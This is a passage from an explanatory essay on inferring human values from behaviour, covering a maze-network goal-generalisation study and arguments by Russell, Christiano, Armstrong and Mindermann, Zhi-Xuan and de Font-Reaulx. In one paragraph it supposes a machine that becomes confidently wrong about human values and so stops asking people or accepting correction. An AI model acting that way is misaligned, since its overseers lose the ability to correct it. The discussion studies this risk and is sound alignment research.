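Developers know how they trained an AI system, which can help them predict what it will do where its past behaviour leaves several possibilities open. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with neural networks that moved through small mazes. During training, each network got a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some networks then had a second stage of training with a different object.

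A network that always goes to the red cross may have learned to seek red things, crosses or both. To find out which, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the network reached first. They tested 108 networks, each with a different training history, on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

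The networks' choices were surprisingly consistent, since nothing in the training required them to be. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near ties, these scores correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

The networks' preferences were less predictable. The one trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. In general, shape mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the networks valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

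Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model gives each network ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. It uses the same 57 settings for every network, such as how quickly crosses become attractive. For this part, they added networks that had trained with distracting objects, bringing the total to 298.

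They measured the error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with 0 as a perfect score:

| Prediction method | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage training, after fitting only one-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every result | 0.368 | 0.378 |

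The model did almost as well on the held-out networks, which are unseen agents, as it did when fitted to all the data, where its error was 0.151. It did much better than the Civilization IV classifiers. One likely reason is that the researchers trained networks on every combination of colour and shape, so the model could learn what each feature contributed.

The order of the stages made little difference on held-out histories, so most of the benefit came from knowing which goals the network had trained on at any stage. The model predicted the favourite object in 88% of clear cases, but this figure comes from the same data used to fit the model.

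Brown and Young studied one type of network in one type of maze, and trained each network once, in at most two stages. Large language models go through many more stages, with goals that don't divide neatly into colours and shapes. The method also has no obvious equivalent for people, whose upbringing is not a list of rewarded objects, so it is better suited to predicting what AI systems will pursue than to teaching them what people value.

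### From six leaders to value learning

The Civilization IV results point to a possible problem for value learning, though they are not clear evidence against it. The classifiers learned from agents with known preferences, but failed on new leaders and most human players. A value-learning system must similarly base its model of how preferences lead to behaviour on other agents, a few well-studied volunteers or an assumption about human planning, and then apply that model to everyone.

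But the experiments were a poor test of what is possible, because they used only six training leaders and the classifiers took one row of measurements at a time. ToMnet did nearly as well on unseen agents as on known ones when the two groups were alike, so failure on unseen agents isn't inevitable.

A value-learning system could also observe the same person for years, making that person a known agent. The 2010 classifier beat the baseline on all six flavours for known leaders, but it was trained on the correct labels for those leaders, and years of observation don't provide labels. The system would learn the person's habits very well but could still be wrong about which ones the person wants to break.

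Asking people questions is a better approach because it produces a different kind of evidence. A system could ask someone which of two results they prefer, show them its plan, and let them correct it. Machado's volunteers gave answers that were hard to interpret, but they ticked boxes only once, after the game, and nobody asked follow-up questions.

The game results are therefore weak evidence about whether machines can learn human values, but stronger evidence about how to test a machine meant to do so. Good results on familiar people in familiar situations would not be enough, and developers would have to report separately how the machine did with new people and in new situations. No such test is available for the situations that matter most, such as disasters that have never happened, so people have to rely on the assumptions behind the inference.

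### Positions on learning values from behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Skalse's co-authors, is the best-known advocate of learning human preferences from behaviour. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. These machines are uncertain what those preferences are, and they treat human behaviour, including what people say and write, as the ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty gives the machines a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off.

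A machine's uncertainty about what people value protects them only while it lasts, and only if their true values are among the possibilities the machine considers. In the example of the monument, the machine might start out uncertain, watch a hundred choices and become sure of the wrong value. It would then have no reason to ask. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Milli and colleagues as showing that a wrong model of human rewards can lead to disastrous decisions with high confidence. Russell's proposal therefore needs a machine that is also uncertain about its model of how people make choices.

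In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any circumstances. He argues that even then, we don't know how to work out what the person wants. A perfect model of someone's behaviour also predicts their mistakes, and to do better than the person, a machine has to know which actions are mistakes.

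One reply is that many useful tasks don't require identifying the correct reward function. If the same route home is best under every reward function that fits a driver's behaviour, a machine can take that route. Skalse and colleagues show when this works. But it works best when the machine does roughly what the person would have done in the same environment, and Christiano is worried about machines that do much more.

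Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, concludes from his work with Mindermann that machines need what the two call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them, and conclude that people must already share such assumptions.

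This makes their conclusion less discouraging than it first appears. The modest assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they don't is enough to reject the anti-rational Hatshepsut. Deciding how much of a normal person's behaviour is a mistake is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt at this promising. In it, the program starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

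Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of human values, and that people may hold values they can't rank on a single scale. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of an assistant, and agreed on by the people affected. This avoids having to find one correct reward function for each person. However, an assistant can't apply a standard such as "act in the client's interest" without some idea of what the particular client wants.

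More recently, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposed inferring values from other values, because people care about far more things than their behaviour can ever show. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he doesn't want one there. Other people can tell this because they know he values his health.

On this view, something can be valuable in itself or because it makes other valuable things more likely. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and not having it a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, the vaccine is worth:

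(−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5

A machine given Miriam's beliefs and her attitude to flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, even if she has never been offered one. De Font-Reaulx complains that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this connection and infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The two explanations predict the same choice as long as the vaccine works. If a new strain makes it useless, and Miriam knows this, its value to her falls to 0, but a machine with the wrong explanation would still predict that she wants it.

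This is the most direct answer to the problem of new situations, but the machine still has to learn Miriam's basic values from what she does or says, and that inference is less reliable than the reverse. She might get vaccinated because her employer requires it, for example. The machine also has to know what she believes, and her beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he thinks it has a negligible effect on his health. A machine could correctly infer both the wish and the false belief and still need to know whether to help him smoke, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open.
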